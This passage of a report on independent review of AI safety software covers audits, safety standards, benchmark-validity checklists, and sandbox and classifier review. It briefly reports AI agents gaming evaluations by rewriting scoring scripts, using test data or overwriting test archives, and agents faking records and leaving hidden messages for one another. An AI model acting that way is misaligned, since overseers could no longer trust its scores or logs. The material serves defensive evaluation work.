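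An average of this kind can hide a serious weakness. Suppose only three checks apply to a project, and it scores 10 for avoiding dangerous automation scripts (critical), 0 for code review (high) and 10 for having a licence (low). The overall score is (10 × 10 + 0 × 7.5 + 10 × 2.5) ÷ 20, or 6.25, even though nobody reviews the code.

Some checks are also easy to satisfy without doing much. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) reports that Scorecard tested for a security policy by looking for a file named SECURITY.md. The study examined whether higher scores went with fewer vulnerabilities in packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities, and the study's models explained only 9–12% of the variation in their number.

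Zahan and Williams, two of the same researchers, later tried again with better data in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025). They blame the earlier result partly on a small dataset of 2,422 packages and a failure to account for project size or age. The earlier study had also compared scores from a single date with every vulnerability ever reported. The new study covered 146,951 npm repositories and counted only the vulnerabilities open at the time, including those in each project's dependencies. They then paired projects that scored above the median with similar projects that scored below it.

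In this study, higher scores went with fewer open vulnerabilities and quicker routine updates. In the paired comparison, however, higher-scoring projects also seemed to take longer to replace outside code that had a known vulnerability, although large, new and popular projects with high scores tended to be faster. All the scores date from one moment, so the study can't show that good practices came first and fewer vulnerabilities followed.

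The code review result is the most instructive. In the paired comparison, projects that reviewed more of their code had more known vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams suggest that review brings vulnerabilities to light, which is plausible, though their data can't confirm it. The number of known faults in any software, including an evaluation suite, depends on both how many exist and how hard people have looked, so a project with forty tracker entries about a faulty grader may be better than one with fewer.

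Zahan and colleagues report that the software company Sonatype trained models on the Scorecard scores of 12,786 Java projects to identify those with known vulnerabilities, and that the company found code review to be among the most useful checks. Zahan and Williams object that sorting projects into vulnerable and not vulnerable doesn't show how strongly a practice is related to security, or in which direction.

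Research code tends to score lower on Scorecard than professionally run open-source projects. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) gives a median score of 2.9 for 5,937 research repositories, against 3.9 for Apache Software Foundation projects. Evaluation code written for a paper would probably score nearer the lower figure. It is therefore worth running Scorecard on such code, which takes minutes and may reveal an unprotected repository that someone could tamper with. But Scorecard can't replace a reviewer, because none of its checks test whether a grader is right or a sandbox is closed.

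### Audits with a separate funder

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit launched in 2015, arranges security audits of open-source projects. A funder pays, an outside security firm does the audit, and OSTIF publishes the results. In its announcement of the audit of KEDA, a tool that adds or removes computing capacity as demand changes, OSTIF credits the firm 7ASecurity and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports widely used cloud software.

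By its own count, OSTIF published 24 audits in 2025, worked with ten funders and reported 231 findings with security impact. Maintainers fixed over 98% of these findings, including all of medium severity or worse. OSTIF (2026) reports separately that audits funded by the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, produced 66 findings for $642,000, or a little under $10,000 each. But the money also paid for better fuzzing (testing a program with large amounts of random or malformed input).

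The arrangement solves part of the payment problem, because the maintainers don't pay the auditor and the funder has little to gain from a flattering report. Maintainers get a free expert review and sometimes a reward. Since 2021, 13 projects have reached "graduated", CNCF's highest maturity level, after an OSTIF audit (CNCF, 2024).

OSTIF depends on funders and has good reason to publicise its results, and its repair rate covers only the faults that auditors found. The more important limit for AI safety software is that security auditors look for faults an attacker could exploit. Misreading honest answers is not such a fault, so an audit of the usual scope could pass a grader that does this. The funding model would still work if the auditors' brief included the grader's accuracy.

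### The safetensors audit

The closest precedent in AI is an audit of safetensors, a library and file format that Hugging Face created for storing models. The usual older format, pickle, can carry hidden code that runs when someone opens the file, so a malicious model can take over a user's computer. Safetensors is meant to hold only data. People rely on it for protection, though it doesn't test or restrict models, and a fault in it would make an unsafe file look safe.

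Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, name EleutherAI, a research organisation, as the client that engaged their firm, Trail of Bits. According to the clients' announcement, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face ordered the audit in close collaboration with EleutherAI and Stability AI. By either account, Hugging Face, which made the library, was close to the commissioning, so the audit was less independent than an OSTIF audit with a separate funder.

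After a call on 15 March 2023, two consultants reviewed one frozen version of the code from 20 to 24 March, two person-weeks of work in total. The brief set out questions, including whether an attacker could run code through the library, whether the library checked its input well enough, and whether the format's specification was clear. The consultants read the code, ran nine analysis tools and wrote tests that fed the library random data. They delivered a draft on 27 March. Hugging Face then made fixes, and Trail of Bits checked each one on 26 April. The final report of 3 May listed the findings and what had happened to each.

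Of the auditors' ten findings, none was of high severity, three were medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined. The most notable was that the library didn't check that a file ended where the model's data ended, so someone could attach a second file in another format. Two programs could then open the same file and load different models. This matters for AI safety because an evaluator might test one model while users ran the other. The auditors demonstrated the technique by making their own report both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive.

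The audit also showed that test coverage figures can mislead. The library's tests ran over 87% of its lines, which the auditors considered sufficient. But very few tests covered bad input, which was the important part to test in software meant to cope with hostile files.

Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings. It reversed its fix for the other, an informational finding about empty blocks of data, because other libraries produce files that contain them. A finding could be marked as resolved while the fault remained. One finding concerned a script that converts old pickle files to the new format and could run malicious code in the process. The auditors couldn't rate the severity because they didn't know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its own servers. They marked the finding as resolved after Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message.

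*Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, by the security company HiddenLayer, later showed that an attacker could compromise the hosted service that used this script. The auditors had spotted the dangerous code, and their long-term advice was to change it or remove the script, but they lacked a fact that someone at Hugging Face could have told them. A similar gap was central to Anthropic's incidents with Irregular. Readers of the report would also have learned more from a status such as "warning added, fault remains" than from "resolved".

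The clients' headline made a stronger claim than the audit report. Dahlgren and colleagues wrote of "significant flaws" and cautioned readers not to treat the findings as a complete list. EleutherAI conceded in the body of its announcement that nobody can prove the absence of flaws, and linked to the full report, so readers could compare the two. If the clients had published only the announcement, nobody outside would have known about the script.

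An audit like this suits a sandbox or the code around a safeguard classifier, where the main question is what a hostile party could do. Other reviews could easily copy its practices of examining a fixed version of the code, agreeing on questions beforehand and checking the repairs. Trail of Bits has continued to work on AI software. Its catalogue entry for the audit, *SafeTensors* (2023), links to two reviews dated September 2026, one of an OpenAI product and one of a Google product.

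### Degrees of independence in IEC 61508

Security auditors decide case by case how independent to be from a client, but safety engineers have written rules for this. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from hazards, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when pressure rises too far. It requires a functional safety assessment, in which an assessor examines the evidence and judges whether the system is safe enough. It also sets the minimum level of independence between the assessor and the people who did the work.

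An independent person took no part in the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation is separate in its management and resources. The minimum level of independence required rises with the harm that a failure could cause. For the design of the safety system, including its software, it rises with the safety integrity level (SIL), a measure of how reliable the system has to be. Among systems that act only when needed, a SIL 1 system may fail up to one time in ten, while a SIL 4 system must fail less than once in 10,000 times.

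| Worst consequence of failure | Safety integrity level, for design work | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | SIL 1 | Person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | SIL 2 | Person, or department for new or complex designs |
| Several deaths | SIL 3 | Department, or organisation for new or complex designs |
| Very many deaths | SIL 4 | Organisation |

In the middle rows, the choice depends on whether the team has built anything similar before, how complex the design is, and how new the design and the technology are. Most AI safety software would fall on the stricter side because it is new almost by definition.

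Matching the reviewer's independence to the consequence of failure transfers easily to AI safety software. A test of general knowledge might need review only by a colleague who did not write it, while a sandbox for a model that can attack real networks would need review by an outside organisation. The reliability levels are harder to transfer. Nobody has a failure rate for a monitor watching a model that may change its behaviour to avoid notice, as engineers have for a pressure valve that sticks. Developers would have to use the consequence column and agree on what the worst consequence is.

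The standard also permits assessment inside the company in most cases. Another department can assess a familiar SIL 3 design, although a failure could kill several people. Even a separate organisation can have a financial interest in the result. *sec-certs* (2023) describes this problem in Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, where vendors pay the laboratories that evaluate them. The paper also reports that stricter evaluation requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities in most of the categories it examined. Strict requirements may therefore help when vendors pay their evaluators, but makers of better products may simply choose stricter evaluations.

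### NASA's independent verification and validation

NASA also gives its software reviewers a budget that the project under review doesn't control. It founded its Independent Verification and Validation Program in 1993, following recommendations from the commission on the Challenger disaster and from the National Research Council. Verification checks that software meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification describes what the mission needs. The program's analysts, based in Fairmont, West Virginia, choose their own methods and report to managers outside the project.

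NASA requires its Independent Verification and Validation program to review the software of its largest projects, some mid-sized ones and any others that the agency's head of safety selects. The analysts can't examine everything, so they rank a spacecraft's software functions by risk and follow the riskiest from the requirements through the design and code to the tests. They ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond when conditions are bad. They log each problem with a severity, and the project has to respond and track the problem until it is closed.

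NASA's review runs for years alongside development, so the analysts can question a requirement before anyone has written code for it. Nearly all the reviews of AI software described so far began after the software was finished or had failed. NASA can review for that long because a spacecraft takes years to build and the agency pays for both the development and the review. An evaluation that a team writes in a month needs a lighter review, but the team could still ask an outsider to read the plan first, as Arcadia Impact's volunteers did for one another.

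One weakness of ranking by risk is that people tend to think of the spacecraft as the risky part. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a ground program reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while the navigation team expected newton-seconds. The investigation board listed inadequate verification and validation of the ground software among the contributing causes. In AI, people similarly focus on the model and can easily mistake test harnesses and graders for supporting equipment.

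### Delegated review and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators rarely have enough specialists to check everything themselves. For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do part of its work. At Boeing, selected engineers approved designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. The FAA made the decisions it considered most important itself and supervised the rest.

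The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, found in October 2019 that the FAA had not been fully aware of how MCAS worked and so could not independently judge whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, so no reviewer was well placed to see all of it. In September 2020 the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published a final report on the 737 MAX. It described a 2012 Boeing simulator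 test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the FAA.

The committee staff also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of these engineers. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The engineers were skilled and had formal authority from the regulator, but their careers depended on the company whose work they were approving.

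Delegation was only part of the failure. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within a few seconds, and an outside reviewer who accepted that assumption might also have approved the design. But a delegated reviewer cannot easily challenge their employer's assumptions, and the FAA had too little information to challenge them itself.

AI companies have a similar arrangement when their own staff review the sandboxes and graders that outsiders have to trust, but no regulator like the FAA supervises them. Changing a grader or a sandbox's settings after the review is a smaller version of the late change to MCAS, which is a reason to show the reviewer such changes as they happen.

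Congress kept the delegation system but tightened it in December 2020. Under the new law, the FAA approves the individual engineers whom large manufacturers choose to act on the FAA's behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. A developer could adopt both rules for its internal reviewers without waiting for a law. An outside body would approve the appointments, and reviewers could contact that body directly when a manager objects to a finding.

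## What should a reviewer's checklist contain?

The Journal of Open Source Software's checklist has no item on whether a grader grades correctly. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), covers graders in detail. It is for benchmarks in which an AI agent works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a grader judges the end result.

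### Two conditions for a valid test

The checklist is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the agent if, and only if, the agent did the task. Task validity fails if a shortcut lets an agent solve the task without that ability, or if no agent can solve it. Outcome validity fails if the grader passes bad work or rejects good work.

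The best-known failure in the paper comes from τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. Some of its airline tasks involve requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes the agent if the booking database is unchanged. An agent that returns nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

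Zhu and colleagues drew their items from 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers use or that won awards, published accounts of faults, the literature on software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist has 43 items, with 10 on the task, 20 on the grader and 13 on how the builders report results. Most of the grader items are specific to one grading method, so a reviewer answers only those that apply.

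### Items on the task

The items on tools cover failures unrelated to the agent's ability. If the prompt doesn't state which software versions are installed, an agent may write code for the wrong one. If a task depends on an outside service, the service has to accept as many requests as the agent needs. WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of popular websites, limited the rate of requests, which stopped agents from finishing some tasks. The test should also detect when a service goes down and stop, because otherwise the outage looks like the agent's failure.

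The items on the environment cover state left over from earlier runs, access to the answers, and changes over time. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, doesn't restore the database between runs, so one agent's changes could affect the next. SWE-Lancer, which sets freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. But an agent could list and overwrite the archive's files without the password, so it could swap in a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any work. OSWorld, which tests computer use, relied on live websites for some tasks. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered one agent's measured success there by 28 percentage points.

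A later experiment supports the item on access to answers. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave agents 12 tasks from unmodified published scientific repositories. The agents gamed five of them, for example by using test data to choose a model or by rewriting the evaluation script. The team then put the test data out of the agents' reach and had a separate agent do the scoring. The team's audits found no gaming in later runs, but it had also repaired the tasks by then, so the separation may not fully explain the improvement.

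The remaining task items concern mistakes by the builders. Someone should have verified the stored answers and confirmed that each task is solvable, ideally with a program that solves every task automatically. Reviewers should also look for odd results in trial runs, such as agents repeatedly failing easy tasks, which may mean the tasks are impossible, or succeeding only on hard ones, which may mean there is a shortcut.

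### Items on the grader

The table gives the main checks for each grading method, with faults that Zhu and colleagues found or collected.

| Grading method | What the reviewer checks | Example of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text | The grader accepts other wordings, notices "not", and doesn't reward guessing or listing every possible answer | An agent that output all the data passed 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks |
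| A model as judge | Evidence shows that the judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people, and that it resists manipulation | WebArena's judge accepted a journey of 45 + 8 minutes when the stored answer was 63 |
| Unit tests, which run parts of a program | People have checked the tests, and a measure such as code coverage supports their quality | A SWE-bench test covered data missing from both columns at once, so a repair that failed when only one had a gap still passed |
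| Fuzz tests, which compare a program with a correct one on random inputs | The inputs vary in every relevant way and can reveal a fault | KernelBench, on code for graphics chips, varied the values but not their layout in memory, and overstated correctness by 31 points |
| End-to-end tests, which act out a user's whole task | The tests cover every branch and give the same result each time | SWE-Lancer's fixed time limits could fail correct work on a slow machine |
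| Comparing the system's final state | The grader knows all correct end states and checks what should not have changed | OSWorld checks only the relevant parts, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and pass |

The random tests in the checklist's fuzz-testing row can miss bugs when a program gives the same output for a wide range of inputs. For example, one common function returns zero for every negative number, so a broken version that always returns zero would pass any test that used only negative numbers.

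Zhu and colleagues also include items for tests that compare a final answer with the expected one or compute a quality measure. The task should state the required answer format, a lucky guess should be unlikely to pass, and an agent should not be able to raise the measure without doing the work.

### Items on the report

Some faults are impractical to remove, so the last 13 items cover how to report the remaining ones to users. Builders should publish the data and grading code, guard against the questions leaking into training data, estimate the effect of known flaws, and give confidence intervals. They should also report how people and trivial agents score.

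Zhu and colleagues show what this involves in a model report on BIRD. A check of 500 tasks had found that 11.65% of the stored answers were wrong. If *e* is the share of wrong stored answers and *p* is the measured success rate, they estimate the true rate as *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. The first-place system scored 74.9%, so its estimated true rate is 0.1165 + 0.767 × 0.749, or about 69.1%, with a 95% interval from 66.8% to 71.4%. Given that uncertainty, its true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth.

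The formula assumes that a wrong stored answer always reverses the grade. That is reasonable for a pass, since a system that matches a wrong answer is usually wrong itself, but doubtful for a fail, because a system can differ from a wrong answer and still be wrong. The estimate is therefore probably too generous, but it is more informative than 74.9% alone.

### What happened when researchers applied the list

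Zhu and colleagues scored ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each checklist item satisfied. Seven had faults under the task items, seven under the grader items, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Nine did not report the score of a trivial agent, a check that would have exposed the problem with τ-bench.

The counts mix serious and minor faults. MLE-bench is among the seven benchmarks with task faults only because its prompt omits the versions of tools such as Python, while SWE-Lancer is included because an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. The researchers measured the effects of the more serious faults in experiments, and those results are stronger evidence than the counts.

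The researchers did the scoring themselves, and they report no second scorer and no measure of agreement. They do publish a one-line reason for every point, so outsiders can check them, and some of the reasons don't hold up:

- SWE-bench Verified gets the point for verified test cases, though the stated reason is that the tests come straight from GitHub and the paper mentions no verification. OpenAI later found many of those tests to be faulty.
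- The main text criticises WebArena for using a model judge without validating it, but the score sheet awards the point because WebArena's own paper had measured the judge's accuracy.
- The introduction presents the do-nothing agent on τ-bench as a failure of task validity. On the score sheet, τ-bench passes all ten task items and loses the points under the grader.

A second scorer would probably have caught the contradictions. The SWE-bench entry also shows a weakness in how the items are worded. A reviewer can answer "Has someone verified the tests?" from a paper, without opening the tests, but would have to run the grader to answer "Submit a correct solution written in an unusual way, and a wrong one that looks right. What does the grader give each?"

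The paper's last case study is CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known vulnerabilities. One kind of attack extracts data by telling the database to pause if a guess is right, then timing the reply. The grader only checked the database log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This overstated performance by 32.5%. Another attack was meant to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. Agents passed it so consistently in trial runs that the researchers became suspicious and found that agents could contact the server directly. Closing that route cut success rates by 10%.

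These corrections are large, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement. But Zhu also led the work on CVE-Bench, so the case shows that the checklist helped builders repair their own benchmark. It doesn't show whether the checklist helps an outsider who has never seen the code, or whether checklists improve reviews in general.

### Two lists from the UK

Before Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* became a self-review tool, contributors had to upload a summary of the evaluation's quality, a report on its validity, and an analysis of the transcripts for each model they tested, or of a random 100 per model if there were more. The checklist assigned some checks to people and others, on code style, tests, documentation and licences, to an AI agent, which could do them by reading the code. According to Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, the automated review can't show whether an evaluation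 works.

Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Validity Review* explains the three main questions that the validity report answers. Name validity is whether the name fits what the test measures. An evaluation called "Critical Infrastructure Hacking" that contains only beginners' puzzles fails, and so does a test of power-seeking that merely asks the model whether it would seek power. Dataset validity is whether a model could both succeed and fail at each question with the tools it has. Scoring validity is whether the grader measures the outcome itself rather than something loosely related to it, such as whether code compiles. Before answering these questions, the reviewer collects every claim in the documentation and checks it against the code, because a fabricated evaluation may mix true claims with false ones.

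*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, lists the requirements and recommendations for adding a test to the UK institute's own suite for AI agents. A submission must score automatically, include tests for any custom grader, and come with a log in which a person or a leading model completes at least one question in each category. Reviewers can check most of these requirements with little judgement, for example by confirming that the log is included.

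| Point of comparison | Zhu and colleagues | Inspect Evals | Black and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that tasks are solvable | A program that solves every task | The reviewer traces the steps to success | A log of one solved question per category |
| Passing without ability | Items on guessing, shortcuts and trivial agents | The reviewer asks whether failure is possible | No specific item |
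| Models as graders | Evidence of accuracy and agreement with people | Comparison with 50–100 trusted labels to start | Recommended only for matching a reply to a known answer |
| Reading the logs | Odd results in trial runs | Scans for outages, format errors, cheating and refusals | A manual check of runs by a leading model |

The figure of 50–100 labels comes from Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, which warns that ordinary error bars don't show when a judge's standards differ from an expert's. Inspect Evals also considers an error rate of up to 10% in the transcripts good, and 5% or less ideal. Those thresholds may be acceptable for ranking models, but they are lax for a test that decides whether a model is safe to release, since the errors could be larger than the margin by which the model passed.

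One solved question per category is weak evidence that the others are solvable, and the UK standard would not have caught the do-nothing agent. But it does include advice that the other lists lack. Black and colleagues recommend asking an expert in the field how they would do the task, because experts often have special tools. Testing an agent without those tools can make it look much less capable than it would be in an expert's hands.

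### Items for a sandbox

All these lists treat the sandbox as part of a test, and most of their sandbox items are meant to keep the score valid. An environment with an open internet connection could pass all ten of Zhu and colleagues' task items. In the Inspect Evals validity review, the reviewer notes whether the internet is available, but judges this from the configuration files. In the Irregular incidents, people were mistaken about whether the internet was available. Inspect Evals has a separate audit of whether the evaluations its users download are safe to run.

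General guidance on securing containers, such as guidance from the US standards institute NIST, is a sensible starting point for the machine itself. The items below adapt the benchmark lists and add lessons from the 2026 incidents. The reviewer does each one from inside a working copy, using the same settings as real runs.

- Try to read, change and delete files outside the sandbox, including the answers and the grader. SWE-Lancer's archive is the reason to try writing as well as reading.
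- Check what permissions the system under test has. Inspect Evals recommends running tools without administrator rights unless there is a documented need.
- Try every network route, including outside addresses by name and by number, other sandboxes, shared package stores and the test's own servers. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in a package store, and CVE-Bench's agents reached a server that should have been off limits.
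- Look up every invented company name and address in the scenario, in case it belongs to someone.
- Leave a marked file in one run and search for it in the next. Do the same with databases, shared storage and graphics memory, because KernelBench left correct answers in memory where an agent's code could find them.
- Switch off the firewall or whatever else enforces the isolation. The run should stop. If it carries on with an open connection, a routine crash could expose real systems.
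- Compare the sandbox's logs with a record made outside it, such as the network's own traffic log. Black and colleagues recommend logs in which an agent's actions are easy to follow, but METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked records, so a log that the agent can edit isn't enough. Ask who reads the logs during a run.
- Record the versions of all the software in the sandbox, and repeat the tests when they change.

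Trying these things takes longer than reading the settings, perhaps a day or two for a simple sandbox. A reviewer with only an hour should start with the network routes, since a mistake there can harm people outside the test.

### Items for a safeguard classifier

A safeguard classifier is a kind of model judge, so Zhu and colleagues' items on model judges also apply to it. The reviewer compares its labels with human labels, gives it the same message twice to see whether the label changes, and tries to manipulate it.

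The checklist needs separate items for the classifier's two error rates, because a single accuracy figure can hide either one. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier misses 5% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It catches 950 harmful requests and blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten blocked requests is harmful. Its accuracy is 99.0%, but a classifier that never blocks anything would have an accuracy of 99.9%. A reviewer should always ask for the score of this baseline, which is equivalent to the do-nothing agent.

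The reviewer also needs to know where the test data came from, because a classifier tested on the messages it was trained on will look better than it should. The data should cover the languages and formats that real users send, including long conversations and disguised requests, along with harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. The number of messages matters too, because a classifier that catches all of 300 harmful messages could still have a true miss rate as high as 1% on messages of that kind, with 95% confidence. Even a good result on a fixed set overstates the protection, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through.

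The last group of items covers the code around the classifier. The reviewer places a message that the classifier is known to catch at the start, middle and end of a conversation, in an attached file and in a tool's output, and checks that the classifier receives it each time. Then the reviewer makes the classifier time out or crash, to see whether the service lets the request through or refuses it. For benchmarks, Inspect Evals advises letting errors stop the run rather than continuing with broken code. In a live product, stopping disrupts every user, so the maintainers may choose to let low-risk requests through. The reviewer reports a problem if the maintainers never decided what should happen when the classifier fails.

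### A worked review of a refusal test

Holdfast is an invented test with 200 prompts. Its documentation describes it as a measure of whether AI agents resist misuse. The user asks for instructions for a crime in 100 prompts, asks for the administrator's password in 60, and asks the model to send fraudulent emails in 40. A program counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry". The developer reports that its model refused 186 of the 200 requests, or 93%. The reviewer has the code and all the replies, and rates findings as high, medium or low using Inspect Evals' definitions.

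1. Does the name fit? Only the 40 email prompts call for an action, and the model has no tools with which to act. Holdfast measures what a model says, while its documentation promises a test of agents. High.

2. Can a model succeed at every prompt? Yes, since it can always refuse. No finding.

3. Can a model fail at every prompt? No. There is no password for it to reveal and no way for it to send email. The model replied "I'm sorry, I don't have a password" and "I can't send emails", and the program counted all 100 such replies as refusals. High. The maintainers could plant a real password and add a mock email tool that records messages without sending them. Without these prompts, the refusal rate is 86 out of 100.

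4. Does the grader measure refusal? The reviewer labels the 100 replies about crimes by hand. Of the 86 that the program counted as refusals, nine apologise and then give the instructions. Of the other 14, four refuse in words that the program doesn't recognise. The true count is 86 − 9 + 4, or 81. The program got 13 replies wrong, although the errors partly cancel out. Medium, because the result is noisy but points in the right direction.

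5. How do trivial models score? A program that answers "I can't help with that" to everything gets 100%, so Holdfast can't tell a careful model from a useless one. Medium. The maintainers could add harmless prompts and report how many of them the model refuses.

6. What happens when something breaks? The reviewer disconnects the model. The run finishes, the program counts 200 blank replies as compliance, and Holdfast reports a refusal rate of 0%. Medium. A failed connection should stop the run.

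7. Does the environment stay the same between runs? The code loads one fixed version of the prompts and starts a new conversation for each. No finding.

8. Does the report show the uncertainty? The developer gives 93% with no interval. Low, on its own. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 89.5% to 96.5%, but this covers only the luck of which prompts are in the set. It excludes the 81% that the reviewer found by reading the replies, so the developer should add an interval only after repairing the prompts and the grader.

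## Do checklists help reviewers find more faults?

The Holdfast review illustrates how a checklist works, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would do worse without one. To test this, researchers give the same faulty material to reviewers with and without a checklist and count the faults each group finds. The experiments described here used ordinary software or its design documents, not AI safety software. In the closest one, telling reviewers what kind of fault to look for made a large difference, but also giving them a checklist made no measurable difference.

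A checklist could still direct reviewers to kinds of fault they would not have thought of, and remind them of steps they know how to do but might skip. It also leaves a record of what they examined, and allows comparison between projects because every reviewer answers the same questions. Counting faults tests only the first two of these benefits, and a maintainer might reasonably want the record even if reviewers found no extra faults with the checklist.

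### An experiment with 150 developers

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, ran their experiment online with 150 participants, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. About two-thirds reviewed code every day. Each participant reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which let people register for a web service and contained two planted security faults. One wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file whenever a database error occurred. The other scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both faults.

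The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups:

- One group received no special instruction.
- Another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues, and read a definition of a vulnerability.
- A third group received the same instruction and a 22-item checklist. The researchers had shortened it from the 78 items published by OWASP, a foundation that promotes software security.
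- The last group received the instruction and a seven-item checklist in which every item was relevant to the code.

Both checklists covered the planted faults, and the website warned anyone who tried to finish with items unanswered.

| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the MD5 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
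| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

When reviewers without an instruction were asked why they had missed the password in the log, nine said they had been looking for something else, six said they had overlooked the code and four said they lacked the knowledge. One participant who missed the MD5 fault had assumed that there would be "some separate security assessment".

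Instructions also affect how people write code. Braz and colleagues describe earlier work by Naiakshina and colleagues, who gave computer science students a programming task that involved storing passwords. None of the students whose task description left out security stored the passwords securely, while twelve of those asked for a secure solution achieved some level of security.

### Eight times the odds, three times the probability

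Braz and colleagues write in their abstract that the instruction "increases eight times the probability of vulnerability detection". That figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, and it combines all three groups that received the instruction. The odds are the number of reviewers who found a fault divided by the number who didn't. Without the instruction, 8 of 33 reviewers found at least one fault, so the odds were 8 to 25, or 0.32. With it, 84 of 117 did, so the odds were 84 to 33, or about 2.55, which is about eight times as high.

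Reviewers with the instruction had a 72% probability of finding a fault, compared with 24% for those without it, so they were about three times as likely to find one. Odds and probabilities are almost the same for rare events, but they differ more for events as common as this one.

A threefold gain from a sentence or two of instruction is still large. Reviewers with the instruction were about three times as likely to find the MD5 fault and fifteen times as likely to find the password in the log. The larger ratio is uncertain because only one reviewer without the instruction found the password. If two more had found it, the ratio would have been about five.

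Anyone who asks for a review of AI safety software can easily copy this part of the experiment. "Please review this pull request" resembles the task given to the group without an instruction, while "Please look for wrong answers that the grader would accept" tells the reviewer what matters. The gain may be smaller than in the experiment, because experienced developers already know roughly what a security fault looks like but may never have seen a faulty grader.

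### What the sample could detect

The experiment was large enough to show the effect of the instruction, but too small to reliably detect a modest benefit from a checklist. Braz and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 143 participants, but they acknowledge that this figure applied only to the question about the instruction. They could compare the checklists only among the 117 people who had received the instruction.

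Suppose 46% of reviewers given only the instruction find a fault, as happened with the password in the log. With 41 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the checklist raises that share to about 76%. For the same chance of detecting a rise to 56%, it would need about 390 people in each group. A ten-point gain would be worth having on a test that guards against serious harm, but the experiment would probably have missed it.

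Combining the two checklist groups gives a slightly more precise estimate. Of their 76 members, 35 (again 46%) found the password in the log. The 95% interval for the difference from the instruction-only group runs from about 19 percentage points worse to 19 points better. This is good evidence that the checklists did not add another gain as large as the instruction's, which was 43 points for this fault. They may have helped a little, had no effect or hindered reviewers.

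Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end, so those who remained were probably more patient than the average reviewer. And 160 lines is short enough to read twice, which gives a checklist little chance to prevent omissions. A reviewer is more likely to forget something in an evaluation suite with dozens of files. No replication of the experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

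The participants' comments help explain the result. Of the 76 who had a checklist, 32 considered it helpful, although ten participants said they could have found the faults without it. Some went back to the logging code after reading the relevant item, and one remembered MD5's weakness only on seeing the checklist. A few ignored the checklist or read it after finishing the review. Others did not know enough to answer an item correctly, including one who thought MD5 was a good choice.

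A checklist item works best for a reviewer who would recognise the fault but hasn't thought to look for it. If reviewers may not recognise the fault, the item has to describe what a bad answer looks like. For example, a reviewer who trusts MD5 will say that passwords hashed with it are well protected, unless the item lists MD5 as too weak.

### Guided checklists for inexperienced reviewers

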